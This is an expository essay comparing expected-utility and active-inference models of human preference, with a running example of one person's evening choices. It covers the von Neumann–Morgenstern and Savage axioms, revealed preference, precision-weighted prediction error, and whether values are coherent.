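# Human preferences as utility or as prediction, and the assumption that values are coherent

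## What is being modelled, and what coherence means

A model of preference is a mathematical account of what a person wants and how that leads to action. In economics and decision theory, the standard model starts from a *preference relation*, which ranks one option as at least as good as another for the chooser. A *utility function* then gives each outcome a number, higher for preferred outcomes, and the person picks whatever scores highest. A more recent model from neuroscience starts from *predictive processing*, the theory that the brain works by predicting its inputs at many levels and reducing the errors. *Active inference* extends this theory to action by proposing that an agent acts to make its observations match its predictions. On this view, wanting something is roughly predicting it and then making the prediction come true. An older idea, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's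 *Preferences* (2006) traces back to Plato, is that a mind in conflict with itself is like a state whose citizens disagree.

The choice of model rests on an assumption, easily made without noticing, that the wants of a person or a whole group fit together into one consistent ordering. Decision theorists call preferences *coherent* when they obey certain axioms. People who agree about almost everything else in this area still disagree about whether human preferences obey these axioms, and whether they should.

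### One evening, modelled three ways

Every evening after work, Anna either goes for a run or watches television. On Sunday she told a friend that she would rather run, but by Friday she had run only once.

In the utility model, suppose a good run has a utility of 10 for her, an evening of television 6, and a miserable run (rain, a sore knee) 0. The *expected utility* of going out is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If she thinks a good run and a miserable one are equally likely, it is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so she watches television. On a dry evening she puts the chance of a good run at 0.8, which raises the expected utility to 8, so she goes out. Her utilities are the same on both evenings, and only her estimate of the probabilities changes. The model represents probabilities and utilities separately, and the choice depends on both.

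The prediction model begins with a *generative model*, Anna's internal probability model of how hidden causes produce what she observes. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, model wanting a morning coffee as predicting a future in which one is already drinking it. Likewise, Anna on her sofa predicts that she is out running, but she senses that she is sitting down. The gap between the two is *prediction error*. She can remove it by dropping the prediction or by going for a run. Which she does depends on *precision*, the inverse of a prediction's variance, which sets how much weight an error carries. A prediction held with high precision resists revision, so only action will remove the error. The same model explains her evenings in front of the television. Kiverstein and colleagues count habits among the predictions that the brain prioritises,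 and after years of such evenings, being on the sofa may be what Anna predicts most firmly. Running also has the disadvantage of requiring exertion. According to *Toward the unity of pathological and exertional fatigue*, the high-level belief behind a goal-directed action must stay precise for the action to continue, while exertion keeps changing the bodily state that the brain also has to predict.

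On the several-parties model, there may be no single Anna whose wants need describing. Kulveit (2018), in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, describes a mind made of *subagents*, parts with their own aims that can conflict. Each tracks a variable, such as hunger or social status, predicts a desirable value for it, and signals an error when reality falls short. One part of Anna tracks how tired she is and another how fit she is, and their interaction led her to watch television on Tuesday. Kulveit calls this a best guess and warns that he has no formal training in neuroscience, so the model is a hypothesis.

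The three models overlap more than their names suggest. In Kulveit's model, the parts of the mind run on prediction error, but he thinks a utility function may describe a single part better than it describes the whole mind. Someone could accept all three models at once, using each to describe a different level of Anna.

### Choices, preferences, desires and values

Anna watched television on four evenings and ran on one. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by such choices, without reference to mental states, an approach economists call revealed preference. By that standard Anna prefers television to running, at least on most evenings, and her remark on Sunday counts for little.

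But choices also depend on beliefs. If Anna stayed in on Tuesday because she wrongly thought the park had closed, an observer can learn almost nothing from her choice about how she ranks running against television. People also have preferences between things they never choose between, such as which prize to win in a raffle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices, for reasons like these, though revealed preference still has defenders, at least for empirical economics.

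Even when preferences are understood as mental states, the word "preference" can mean several things. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists a disposition to choose one option, a greater liking for it, and an all-things-considered judgement in its favour. Anna could be disposed to choose television, enjoy running more whenever she goes, and be unable to say which is better for her overall. She also has partial preferences, for running with respect to her health and for television with respect to rest, and it is an open question whether these add up to a total preference.

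A desire need not compare anything. Philosophers usually distinguish desire from belief by *direction of fit*. A belief ought to change when it doesn't match the world, whereas a desire that doesn't match the world gives the person reason to change the world. The utility model represents beliefs and desires separately, but researchers who work on the prediction model disagree about whether it needs to. In *Beyond desire?* (2019), the philosopher Andy Clark argues that predictions can serve as both. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, object that one state cannot represent both that my hand is at my side and that I would like it round the mug. They add that people with addictions can crave a drug they expect not to enjoy, which is hard to explain if expecting and wanting are the same thing.

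Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum think the two camps have been arguing about different theories (*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*). In the earlier theory, agents simply hold optimistic predictions about what will happen to them. In the newer one, they score courses of action by a quantity called expected free energy, and they can believe they are in one state while wanting to be in another. If that is right, "the brain only predicts" is true only of the earlier theory.

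When a friend asks Anna why she wants to run, she might mention values such as her health or keeping a promise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these *thick* concepts because they combine description with approval, whereas a preference is *thin* and records only that one option ranks above another. They hold that people construct preferences from their values when they need them. If there is no rate at which two values can be traded off, there may be no preference to discover.

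### Description, mechanism and rationality

"Anna maximises expected utility" can be a claim about behaviour, mechanism or rationality. Suppose a flatmate records Anna's choices and the weather on two hundred evenings, and finds a set of utilities that reproduces every choice. This describes her behaviour, and the description could be correct even if nothing in her brain resembled a utility. The economists Gul and Pesendorfer are content with such a description because, in their view, standard economics does not deal with mental processes at all. The claim about mechanism is much stronger, because it requires her brain to compute and compare such numbers. The claim about rationality concerns how Anna ought to choose, and it could be true even if nobody had ever chosen that way.

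Claims about prediction need the same care. *Active inference goes to school* distinguishes the *free energy principle*, a general statement about any self-organising system that persists over time, from active inference, which aims to explain how agents persist. The principle applies very widely. Yon and colleagues point out that even a birch tree behaves as though it had a predictive model of its surroundings. So being able to describe Anna's evenings as error reduction is weak evidence about what her neurons do.

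What counts as evidence therefore depends on the claim. An experiment in which people break an axiom is evidence against the utility model as a description, but not as a standard. This is roughly Kulveit's position. He doubts that utility functions describe whole minds but still grants the axioms normative force. The standard constrains how preferences fit together and leaves open what to prefer. If Anna chose television every evening of her life and cared nothing for her health, she would break no axiom.

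### The four axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the usual form of the axioms in 1944. The axioms concern *lotteries*. A lottery is a set of mutually exclusive outcomes with a *probability distribution*, which assigns each outcome a probability so that the probabilities sum to 1. Going for a run, for example, is a lottery with a 0.8 probability of a good run and a 0.2 probability of a miserable one. Below, A ≽ B means that A is at least as good as B for the chooser.

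*Completeness* requires that for any two options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. Someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda violates it. This differs from indifference, because if she were indifferent, a small improvement to one option would make her prefer it, and here it probably would not. The axiom's plausibility depends on what a preference is. If preferences are just choices, completeness holds automatically, since a person who must choose will always choose something.

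*Transitivity* requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Anna violates it if she prefers running to swimming because running is free, swimming to television because it is healthier, and television to running because it is warm indoors. Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, see nothing wrong with such a pattern when a different feature matters in each comparison. John Broome replies that how good a fully described option is should not depend on what it is compared with. If the comparison changes what Anna gets, the option's description should include that change.

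*Continuity* requires that if A ≽ B ≽ C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Someone who would not accept any chance of death, however tiny, for ten dollars violates it. Many people say they would refuse any such chance, but they would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, and crossing a road carries a small risk of death.

*Independence* requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred. The best-known violation comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In one version, many people would rather have $2,400 for certain than a draw from a hundred tickets in which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing under either option, the choice is between 34 tickets that pay $2,400 and 33 that pay $2,500, and many people switch to the $2,500. The 66 tickets pay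 the same under both options in each choice, so under independence they should make no difference. People who switch tend to explain that giving up a sure thing is worse than adding a little risk to a gamble, and many decision theorists do not think that is foolish.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them as maximising expected utility. This is why arguments about utility often become arguments about one axiom.

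### Coherent at a time, over time, in belief, and as a group

The axioms apply to one person's preferences at one time. At eight in the morning Anna would rather run that evening than watch television, but at eight in the evening she would rather watch television. Her preferences can satisfy every axiom at both times, even though they have reversed. Whether the reversal is a fault depends on its cause. If she had learned at noon that she had a stress fracture, she would have been right to change her mind.

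Some failures of coherence are present in a person's preferences at a single moment but take years to cause harm. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man wearing a device that causes pain, with a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he can be paid $10,000 to turn it up by one setting, but he can never turn it back. The extra pain at each step is negligible, so he keeps accepting, until he is in so much pain that he would gladly give up the whole fortune to return to 0. Anna's missed runs are a bit like this, because no single one makes a noticeable difference to her fitness.

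Beliefs can be incoherent whatever a person wants. If Anna gives a good run a probability of 0.7 and a miserable one 0.5, she has made a mistake, because the two exclude each other and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage connected coherent beliefs to coherent preferences. Someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails presumably thinks heads more likely, and Savage showed that if a person's preferences obey his axioms, they determine a unique set of probabilities for her beliefs.

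In active inference the connection is even tighter, because wants are themselves represented as probabilities. A *preference distribution*, written p*, is a probability distribution that assigns high probability to wanted outcomes. Because it gives every outcome a number, all outcomes can be compared and ranked without cycles. Modelling Anna with a single preference distribution therefore assumes completeness and transitivity over outcomes, just as giving her a utility function does, so changing from utility to prediction does not by itself remove the assumption.

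Coherence is harder to achieve for groups, even when each member's ranking is coherent. Suppose three flatmates vote on how to spend the evening together. Anna ranks running first, then television, then cards. Ben ranks television first, then cards, then running. Chloe ranks cards first, then running, then television. By two votes to one, the group prefers running to television, television to cards, and cards to running, so its preferences are circular. Something similar can happen within one person. The economists Steedman and Krause showed in 1986 that no rule for combining a person's partial preferences meets four plausible-looking conditions and also guarantees a complete and transitive overall ranking.

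### Where the positions divide

The utility model and the prediction model are formally equivalent if every preference distribution can be rewritten as a utility function and back again without loss. In that case, no record of choices would favour one over the other, and the remaining dispute would be about mechanism. Junker and colleagues find that the newer version of the prediction model resembles Bayesian decision theory, which suggests that the two models overlap at least partly. If the models predict different choices, experiments can test whether people seek reward or avoid surprise when the two conflict.

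Whether people's choices are coherent is a separate, empirical question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that people do have incomplete preferences, and conclude that a utility function at best approximates what a person prefers.

Some of the axioms are better supported than others as requirements of rationality. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness, and most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, ask only that a person could fill the gaps in her preferences without violating the other axioms. Transitivity has firmer support, partly because someone with circular preferences might pay for a series of trades that leaves her where she started. Even if these arguments work for Anna, they may not apply to three flatmates, who have no shared mind that could correct inconsistencies in the group's preferences.

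Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise the assumption that people maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, but still call it "wildly successful" as a foundation for economics. Kulveit worries that assuming coherence can mislead people and AI systems that try to work out what someone wants from what she does. In his example, a person's generative model strongly predicts failure and suffering. She may act to bring them about, because that keeps her prediction error low. An observer who assumed that her behaviour maximised her utility would conclude that she wanted to fail.

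## Preferences as a utility function

Suppose an observer knows only that Anna prefers a good run to an evening of television, and television to a miserable run. Utilities of 10, 6 and 0 fit this ranking, but so do 10, 2 and 0. If a run is equally likely to be good or miserable, its average utility is 5, so she stays in if television is worth 6 and goes running if it is worth 2. The observer therefore can't predict from the ranking alone what she will do under uncertainty, and averaging the utilities is meaningful only if something fixes the sizes of the gaps between them.

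Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other economists, known as *ordinalists*, concluded that choices reveal only the order of a person's preferences. According to the textbook chapter *Preference*, they held that choosing tea over coffee shows which has more utility for someone, but that no such choice could show tea to be twice as good. If they were right, the rule of maximising expected utility would make no sense. The philosopher Frank Ramsey found an answer in 1926 by looking at how people choose between risks, and von Neumann and Morgenstern published a simpler answer using the same approach in 1944.

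### Building the numbers from choices

Take a finite set of outcomes and every lottery over them, including lotteries whose prizes are tickets for other lotteries. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, a person's preferences over these lotteries satisfy the four axioms exactly when, for some utility function u, she ranks the lotteries by

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where lottery L gives outcome x₁ with probability p₁, and so on. They also proved that u is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit. The proof constructs u step by step, and Anna's three outcomes are enough to show how.

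Completeness and transitivity let us rank the outcomes, without gaps or cycles, from the best (the good run) to the worst (the miserable run). We assign the best a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0.

Anna now chooses between television for certain and a lottery that gives a good run with probability p and a miserable run otherwise. She goes out at p = 0.9 and stays in at p = 0.3. Continuity implies that she is indifferent at some probability, and independence implies that there is only one, because a higher chance of the good run always makes the lottery better. If that probability is 0.6, her utility for television is 0.6.

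These three numbers also determine her choices between more complicated lotteries. Suppose it is raining, and Anna can either leave now or wait an hour to see whether the rain stops. If she leaves now, she has a 0.65 chance of a good run. If she waits, there is a 0.7 chance that it will be too late to run and she will watch television, a 0.2 chance of a good run and a 0.1 chance of a miserable one. She is indifferent between television and a 0.6 chance of a good run, so by independence we can replace television with that chance in the lottery. Waiting is then as good to her as a 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.62 chance of a good run. Since 0.62 is less than 0.65, transitivity implies that she prefers to leave now.

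The figure 0.62 is also the expected utility of waiting. The averaging comes from replacing each outcome with a lottery between the best and the worst, so there is no need to assume that Anna averages utilities. The calculation does require that she care only about the final odds, not how many draws it takes to reach them. *Preference* lists this as a fifth condition, the reduction of compound lotteries. Someone who enjoyed the suspense of a second draw would violate it.

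The scale can also go beyond its original endpoints. Suppose Anna likes running with a friend even more, and is indifferent between a good run alone and an even chance of a run with a friend or a miserable run. A run with a friend must then have a utility of 2, because the average of 2 and 0 is 1.

### What the numbers leave open

Multiplying Anna's utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 by 10 gives 10, 6 and 0. Multiplying the original utilities by 50 and subtracting 20 gives 30, 10 and −20. Both new sets rank all lotteries in the same order as the original. In general, if u represents her preferences, so does au + b for any positive number a and any number b.

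The zero and unit of a temperature scale are arbitrary in the same way. Ten and twenty degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so it is meaningless to say that the warmer day is twice as hot. The same is true of saying that Anna likes a good run ten-sixths as much as television. But the ratio between gaps is the same on every scale, so the step from television up to a good run is always two thirds as large as the step from a miserable run up to television.

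This freedom rules out comparing utilities between people. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people rank holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff in the same order, and both would exchange Bangkok for a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. They would make the same choices between lotteries even if one had always dreamed of going to Cardiff and the other merely disliked it least.

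### Risk aversion as the shape of a curve

When outcomes are quantities, such as money or height, utility need not be proportional to the amount. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (Kuhn, 2025) describes a paraglider choosing between two mountains. She has a 0.6 chance of reaching the top of a mountain one kilometre high and a 0.4 chance of reaching the top of one 1.5 kilometres high. If she fails, she ends up in a chasm at height zero. The expected height is 0.6 kilometres either way, so she is indifferent if her utility is proportional to height. If her utility is the square root of height, the lower mountain has an expected utility of 0.6 and the higher one about 0.49, so she chooses the lower, safer one. If her utility is the square of height, the expected utilities are 0.6 and 0.9, so she chooses the higher one.

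Economists call a person *risk averse* if she would rather have the average payout of a lottery for certain than the lottery itself. The utility model represents this with a concave curve, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The idea goes back to the eighteenth century, when Bernoulli used it to explain a puzzle about a casino game. The casino tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds one dollar to the average payout, so the average is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. Bernoulli took utility to be the logarithm of the money. The expected utility is then log 4, so a player with no other wealth should value the game at $4.

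Bernoulli explained a person's caution by what money is worth to her, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the utility curve from her preferences between lotteries. The mathematics is the same, but the HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* notes that the interpretation differs. The paraglider's curve is concave whether she chooses the lower mountain because the extra half kilometre would add little to her flight or because she dislikes taking chances.

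Economists have disagreed about whether people have a numerical utility for outcomes that is independent of risk. According to *Expected utility* (2002), Savage warned against confusing the expected-utility function with this older notion, and Kenneth Arrow called numerical utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". Allais thought that people do have such a utility, and that their attitude to risk is separate from it. The philosopher Lara Buchak's 2013 theory also represents attitudes to risk with a function separate from utility. If Allais or Buchak is right, a concave utility curve can fit someone's choices but misdescribe how much she values the outcomes.

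### Getting beliefs and desires from the same choices

Unlike the weather, a lottery has known odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern treated probabilities as objective chances, whereas Ramsey and Savage treated them as degrees of belief. Utility is harder to measure when beliefs also affect choices. If Anna stays in, she may dislike running or she may expect rain.

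Ramsey's solution begins with a proposition whose truth doesn't matter to her, such as that the number of stars is even. Suppose she is indifferent between a bet that gives her a good run if the number is even and a miserable run if it is odd, and the same bet with the prizes swapped. Her probability for an even number must then be one half, so the proposition can be used like a fair coin toss. Ramsey then looks for two bets on this proposition, one with prizes a and d and the other with prizes b and c, between which she is indifferent. *Notes to Frank Ramsey* (MacBride and Marion, 2019) shows that this indifference implies u(a) + u(d) = u(b) + u(c), so the gap in utility between a and b equals the gap between c and d. Finding enough equal gaps gives a scale of utility, just as marking off equal lengths gives a ruler.

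Once we know Anna's utilities, we can infer her beliefs from her choices. Suppose she is indifferent between television, with a utility of 0.6, and a run that will be good (utility 1) if it stays dry and miserable (utility 0) if it rains. The run's expected utility equals her probability of dry weather, so that probability must be 0.6. This reverses the calculation that gave the utility of television.

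In 1954 Savage proved a full theorem of this kind. He separated *states* of the world, such as dry or rainy weather, from *outcomes*, such as a good run. An *act* assigns an outcome to each state. Savage put six axioms on preferences between acts:

- Preferences are complete and transitive.
- States in which two acts have the same outcome make no difference to which act is better. This is the *sure-thing principle*, which does the work that independence does for lotteries.
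- Outcomes keep the same ranking whatever the state.
- Which of two events a person would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
- She is not indifferent between all acts.
- States divide finely enough that changing what happens in a sufficiently improbable one never reverses a strict preference.

The derivation starts by comparing bets on rain with bets on sequences of coin tosses, which narrows down Anna's probability of rain. The sixth axiom ensures that these comparisons narrow it to a single number. With her probabilities fixed, each act is a lottery over outcomes, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives the utilities. One probability function then represents her beliefs, and one utility function, unique except for the choice of zero and unit, represents her desires.

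The probabilities are unique only if we assume that an outcome is worth the same in every state, which we cannot test by observing choices. Suppose Savage's method gives Anna a probability of one half for dry weather. Her choices would fit equally well if her probability were one third and her utilities were one and a half times as large when it is dry and three quarters as large when it rains. Multiplying each state's probability by its utilities would give the same results, so she would make the same choices.

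Describing outcomes more fully can make the assumption plausible. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, lemonade is better on a hot day, so the outcome should be "lemonade in hot weather". But Savage's theorem requires preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states, including an act that delivers lemonade in hot weather on a cold day. No one could perform that act, and it is unclear why a rational person should have a preference about it.

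Richard Jeffrey avoided such acts in 1965 by treating acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions. His theory lets the probability of a state depend on the act, which is useful for someone deciding whether to smoke, since smoking affects how long she is likely to live. But unlike in Savage's theory, the same preferences can fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two events is more likely. The philosopher James Joyce thinks this is right, because we should not expect reasonable constraints on preferences to reveal every belief. Still, it means that separating beliefs cleanly from desires using choices alone requires assumptions as strong as Savage's.

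### Revealed preference and Afriat's theorem

Samuelson's theory of revealed preference began with shopping, which need not involve lotteries. His central condition, now called the weak axiom, is that if a person buys bundle A when she could have afforded bundle B, she does not buy B when she can afford A.

Suppose Anna spends £50 a month on swimming and the cinema. In May a swim costs £5 and a film £10, and she buys two swims and four films. In June the prices are swapped, and she buys four swims and two films. She could have bought June's bundle in May for only £40, but she chose May's bundle. In June she could have bought May's bundle for £40, but she chose June's. If more swims and films are always better for her, no single utility function fits both months. Her choices would not have conflicted if she had bought four swims and three films in May, and three swims and four films in June,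 because each bundle would have cost £55 in the other month, which is more than her budget.

With more months, three or more bundles can conflict even when no two of them do. A conflict is a circle of bundles in which each was affordable when she bought the next, and at least one was strictly cheaper than the next. No utility function that increases with the goods can fit a record containing such a circle. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that every finite record without one fits some continuous, increasing and concave utility function, under which each purchase was the best bundle she could afford that month.

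The theorem makes it possible to check by arithmetic whether a utility function fits a person's purchases, and experimenters use it to measure how consistent people are. It also shows that if any utility function fits a finite record of purchases, a continuous and concave one does too, so the record can't rule out a function with those properties. Usually many different functions fit. To find out how large the gaps in utility between Anna's outcomes are, an observer still needs to see her choose between risks, or to assume more about her than her purchases show.

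### Summary of choices or something in the mind

According to *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives*, representation theorems such as these provide the most compelling arguments for maximising expected utility. *Preference* sets out the argument in steps. A rational person's preferences satisfy the axioms, and if a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, some utility function represents them. That function is her true utility function, so a rational person ranks lotteries by their expected utility.

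The controversial claim is that this function is her *true* utility function. On the *as-if* reading, the claim is true by definition, because utility is whatever number the construction produces. On the *realist* reading, utility measures how strongly she wants something, which is a fact about her mind, so the constructed function could be wrong.

Suppose Anna runs if the chance of a good run is above 0.6 and otherwise watches television. She follows this rule without calculating an average or assigning a number to television. Her choices between the two are still exactly those of someone with utilities of 1 for a good run, 0.6 for television and 0 for a bad run. An as-if theorist would therefore say that she maximises expected utility, but a realist would need to know more than what she chooses.

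Ramsey seems to have moved towards the as-if view of belief. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, he gives up his earlier psychological reading of probability and instead treats probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

Defining utility by Anna's choices can fail, because some patterns of choice fit no utility function. If no chance of a good run, however high, would make her give up television, there would be no number to assign. The objection that the model is circular, since it explains her choices by numbers taken from those same choices, has more force when theorists may redescribe outcomes at will. They can then remove any apparent violation of an axiom, for example by counting winning nothing after turning down a sure prize as a different outcome from simply winning nothing. Some philosophers respond by restricting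 which differences between outcomes can matter to a rational person. Others, such as Francesco Guala, accept that no preferences need violate the theory and use it to organise a description of what someone believes and wants. Used this way, the theory can no longer show that anyone's preferences are irrational.

The realist has a good argument from other sciences. The ordinalists belonged to a wider movement that wanted to define every psychological state by observable behaviour. Psychologists abandoned that aim partly because they could not explain even the behaviour of simple animals without treating goals and perceptions as inner causes. This supports the view that Anna wants things to different degrees, but it does not show that her brain represents those degrees on a single scale, let alone multiplies them by probabilities.

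### Why economists and decision theorists use the model

Separating beliefs from goals lets us calculate what information is worth. Suppose Anna's utilities are 10 for a good run, 6 for television and 0 for a miserable run, and that a run is equally likely to be good or miserable. Without a forecast she watches television and gets 6. With a perfect forecast she would run on the good evenings and stay in on the bad ones, for an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. The forecast is worth 2 to her even though she does not want forecasts for their own sake. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before she decides.

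Separating probabilities from utilities also allows predictions about situations that nobody has yet observed. If a friend persuades Anna that her knee has healed, the model lowers her probability of a miserable run, keeps her utilities the same, and predicts how often she will now go out. A table of her past choices cannot do this. The rule about a 0.6 chance of a good run gives the same prediction as the model until a new option appears, such as waiting an hour for the rain to stop. The rule doesn't cover that option, but the model can still use her utilities to predict whether she will choose it.

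Game theory needs utilities in which the size of the differences is meaningful, not only the order. If a goalkeeper dives left half the time, each of the striker's options is a lottery, and ranking goals above saves and saves above misses would not always determine where to shoot. Von Neumann and Morgenstern developed their utilities as part of a theory of games to handle such problems. Their theorem does not justify every use of these numbers. *Expected utility* quotes the economist Peter Wakker's observation that using them as a unit of exchange between players is as disputable as using them in welfare theory.

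Welfare analysis also relies heavily on the model. Kuhn notes that the mainstream account of welfare behind economic policy aggregates individuals who act according to expected utility. To add Anna's gains to Ben's losses, however, an economist has to put their utilities on a common scale, which requires a further judgement about how to compare people. Interpreting the economist John Harsanyi's theorem on group utility requires the same judgement.

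The model does not assume that people are selfish. Anna's utility function can put a high value on Ben's happiness, or a lower value on any outcome in which she has lied. Absolute prohibitions are harder to fit into the model. If no benefit could justify killing an innocent person, and nearly every act carries a tiny chance of killing one, it is hard to say which acts remain permissible.

### Shared concepts and learned habits

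Richard Ngo, who writes about AI and the theory of agency, objects that the utility model separates goals and beliefs too sharply. People build both from the same concepts, and those concepts change as they learn. Suppose Anna starts running to get fit. After a year of training, she no longer thinks of fitness as one thing, but as endurance, strength and heart health. Her beliefs have become more accurate, but her goal has changed too, because the single outcome called "fit" to which she assigned utility no longer exists in her thinking. In Savage's theory, learning changes the probabilities of states, but not the set of states or what counts as an outcome.

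Ngo also objects that much of what people do is learned habit. After years of evenings on the sofa, Anna may reach for the remote without considering a run. One could assign utilities that match what she does, but they would misdescribe why she does it.

A defender can reply that the model is an idealisation. Anna's concepts hardly change over a month or two, and economists can revise the list of outcomes when they do. Her habits may also reflect what she wants, because people tend to keep habits that have served them well. The model does not have to fit every evening exactly, either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a common version, *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × expected utility). When β is zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she takes the better option more reliably. If television scores 6 and a run 5, the model with a β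 of about 1.4 predicts that she will watch television on four evenings out of five, as she did that week.

The reply works well for many economic purposes, but random noise cannot represent every departure from the model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people's mistakes are often systematic. For example, people misjudge very high and very low probabilities, and many decisions would take too much computation for anyone to solve exactly. Habits are systematic as well. If Anna moved to a flat beside a park, running would become easier, and the idealised Anna would immediately start going out more. The real Anna might not change her routine for another month. An economist forecasting how many people will use the park next year can probably ignore that delay, but someone who wants to know why Anna stayed in has to account for it.

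## Preferences as predictions that action fulfils

The prediction model can explain why Anna might still spend her evenings on the sofa after moving to a flat beside a park. After years of this routine, her brain may need more than a month to stop predicting it.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed active inference, and philosophers such as Andy Clark and Jakob Hohwy have argued that reducing prediction error explains a very large part of what minds do. The theory's main attraction is economy, since it proposes that an animal perceives its surroundings, learns how they behave, and acts on them by reducing a single quantity. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit told Filan that neuroscientists now find it fairly uncontroversial that the brain predicts its sensory inputs, but still disagree about whether the same mechanism guides action.

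His example of how it might do so is picking up a cup of tea. The brain assumes a future in which the hand holds the cup, and infers the muscle positions most likely to lead there. Lower layers fill in the details, down to how far particular muscle fibres should contract. If the hand is not where the brain predicted, the error drives the muscles to move it there. On this account, reaching for the cup and recognising it require similar calculations.

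Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) point out in *Active inference* that explanations by reward tend to be circular. For example, we say someone goes to the café because coffee is rewarding, but we know coffee is rewarding because she goes to the café. In active inference, coffee is instead an observation like any other, and whether it is worth pursuing depends on her prior expectations. This avoids the circularity only if we can find out what she expects without looking at where she goes.

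### Surprisal and weighted error

The quantity to reduce is *surprisal*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to an observation. An observation with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6. Surprisal depends on the model and the observation, and need not come with a feeling of surprise.

For a continuous measurement such as temperature, suppose the prediction is a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The surprisal of a reading x is then

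−ln p(x) = (x − μ)² / (2σ²) + ln(σ√(2π)).

Precision is 1/σ², so surprisal is half the squared error times the precision, plus a term that does not depend on the reading. If a brain predicts a temperature of 37.0 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the precision is 4, and a reading of 38.0 °C has a surprisal 2 units higher than a reading of 37.0 °C. With a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, the precision is 100, and the same one-degree error raises surprisal by 50 units, 25 times as much.

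The last term matters if the brain can adjust its precision. Without it, the brain could make any error negligible by predicting vaguely enough. But the term grows as σ grows, so vagueness itself adds to surprisal. For an error of one degree, surprisal is lowest when the standard deviation is also one degree.

### A prediction that evidence cannot move

Suppose the brain predicts a body temperature of 37.0 °C and a sensor with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C reads 38.0 °C. The body may be hot, or the sensor may be off. Friston (2010) explains in *Some free-energy puzzles resolved*, a reply to Chris Thornton, that prior expectations resolve this kind of ambiguity. The best estimate of the true temperature minimises the sum of its weighted errors from the prediction and the reading. For Gaussians, this is the average of the prediction and the reading, each weighted by its precision.

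If the prediction's standard deviation is also 0.5, both precisions are 4 and the estimate moves to 37.5. If it is 0.1, the prediction's precision is 100, and the estimate is

(100 × 37.0 + 4 × 38.0) / 104 ≈ 37.04.

The estimate, 37.04, is now about 0.96 of a degree below the reading of 38.0. It is already the best compromise, so further inference cannot reduce the total error, but sweating can by lowering the reading. The two weighted errors add up to about 1.9 when the sensor reads 38.0, and to less than 0.1 once it reads 37.2.

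Kulveit says the theory needs predictions like this one because without them an active inference system would explore just enough to understand its inputs and then try to make its environment more predictable. Nothing would lead it to do anything useful for survival. Researchers call such predictions *fixed priors*, a term he considers very unfortunate. He guesses that evolution first produced simple control systems that regulate the body through chemicals in the blood, and later connected a general-purpose predictive brain to them.

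DNA could not hold enough information to specify someone's career, but it might specify that an animal should seek food, find a mate and, in social species, try to have high status. The animal would learn the rest. Someone who has often been out in ten-degree weather learns to predict that she will be wearing a sweater when she leaves the house. This prediction leads her to pick one up, so it has become something like a goal. Anna's prediction that she will be out running could have developed in the same way, from simpler predictions about her body and her standing among her friends.

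When the estimate in the temperature example is 37.04, the model implies that the body is nearly normal and the sensor is wrong. But a feverish person who wants to cool down usually knows that she is hot. In this version of the theory, a prediction precise enough to cause action also makes the estimate of the current state inaccurate, whereas a desire normally does not.

### Scoring actions by their expected results

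Calculating the surprisal of an observation exactly means adding up the probabilities of every hidden cause that could have produced it, which is usually impractical. Active inference agents therefore reduce *variational free energy*, which Sajid and colleagues write as

F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o).

Here q(s) is the agent's approximate belief about the hidden state s, and p(s | o) is the belief it would reach by applying Bayes' rule exactly to the observation o. The *KL divergence* measures how far q(s) departs from p(s | o). It is never negative, so F is never lower than the surprisal. Perception reduces F by bringing q(s) closer to p(s | o).

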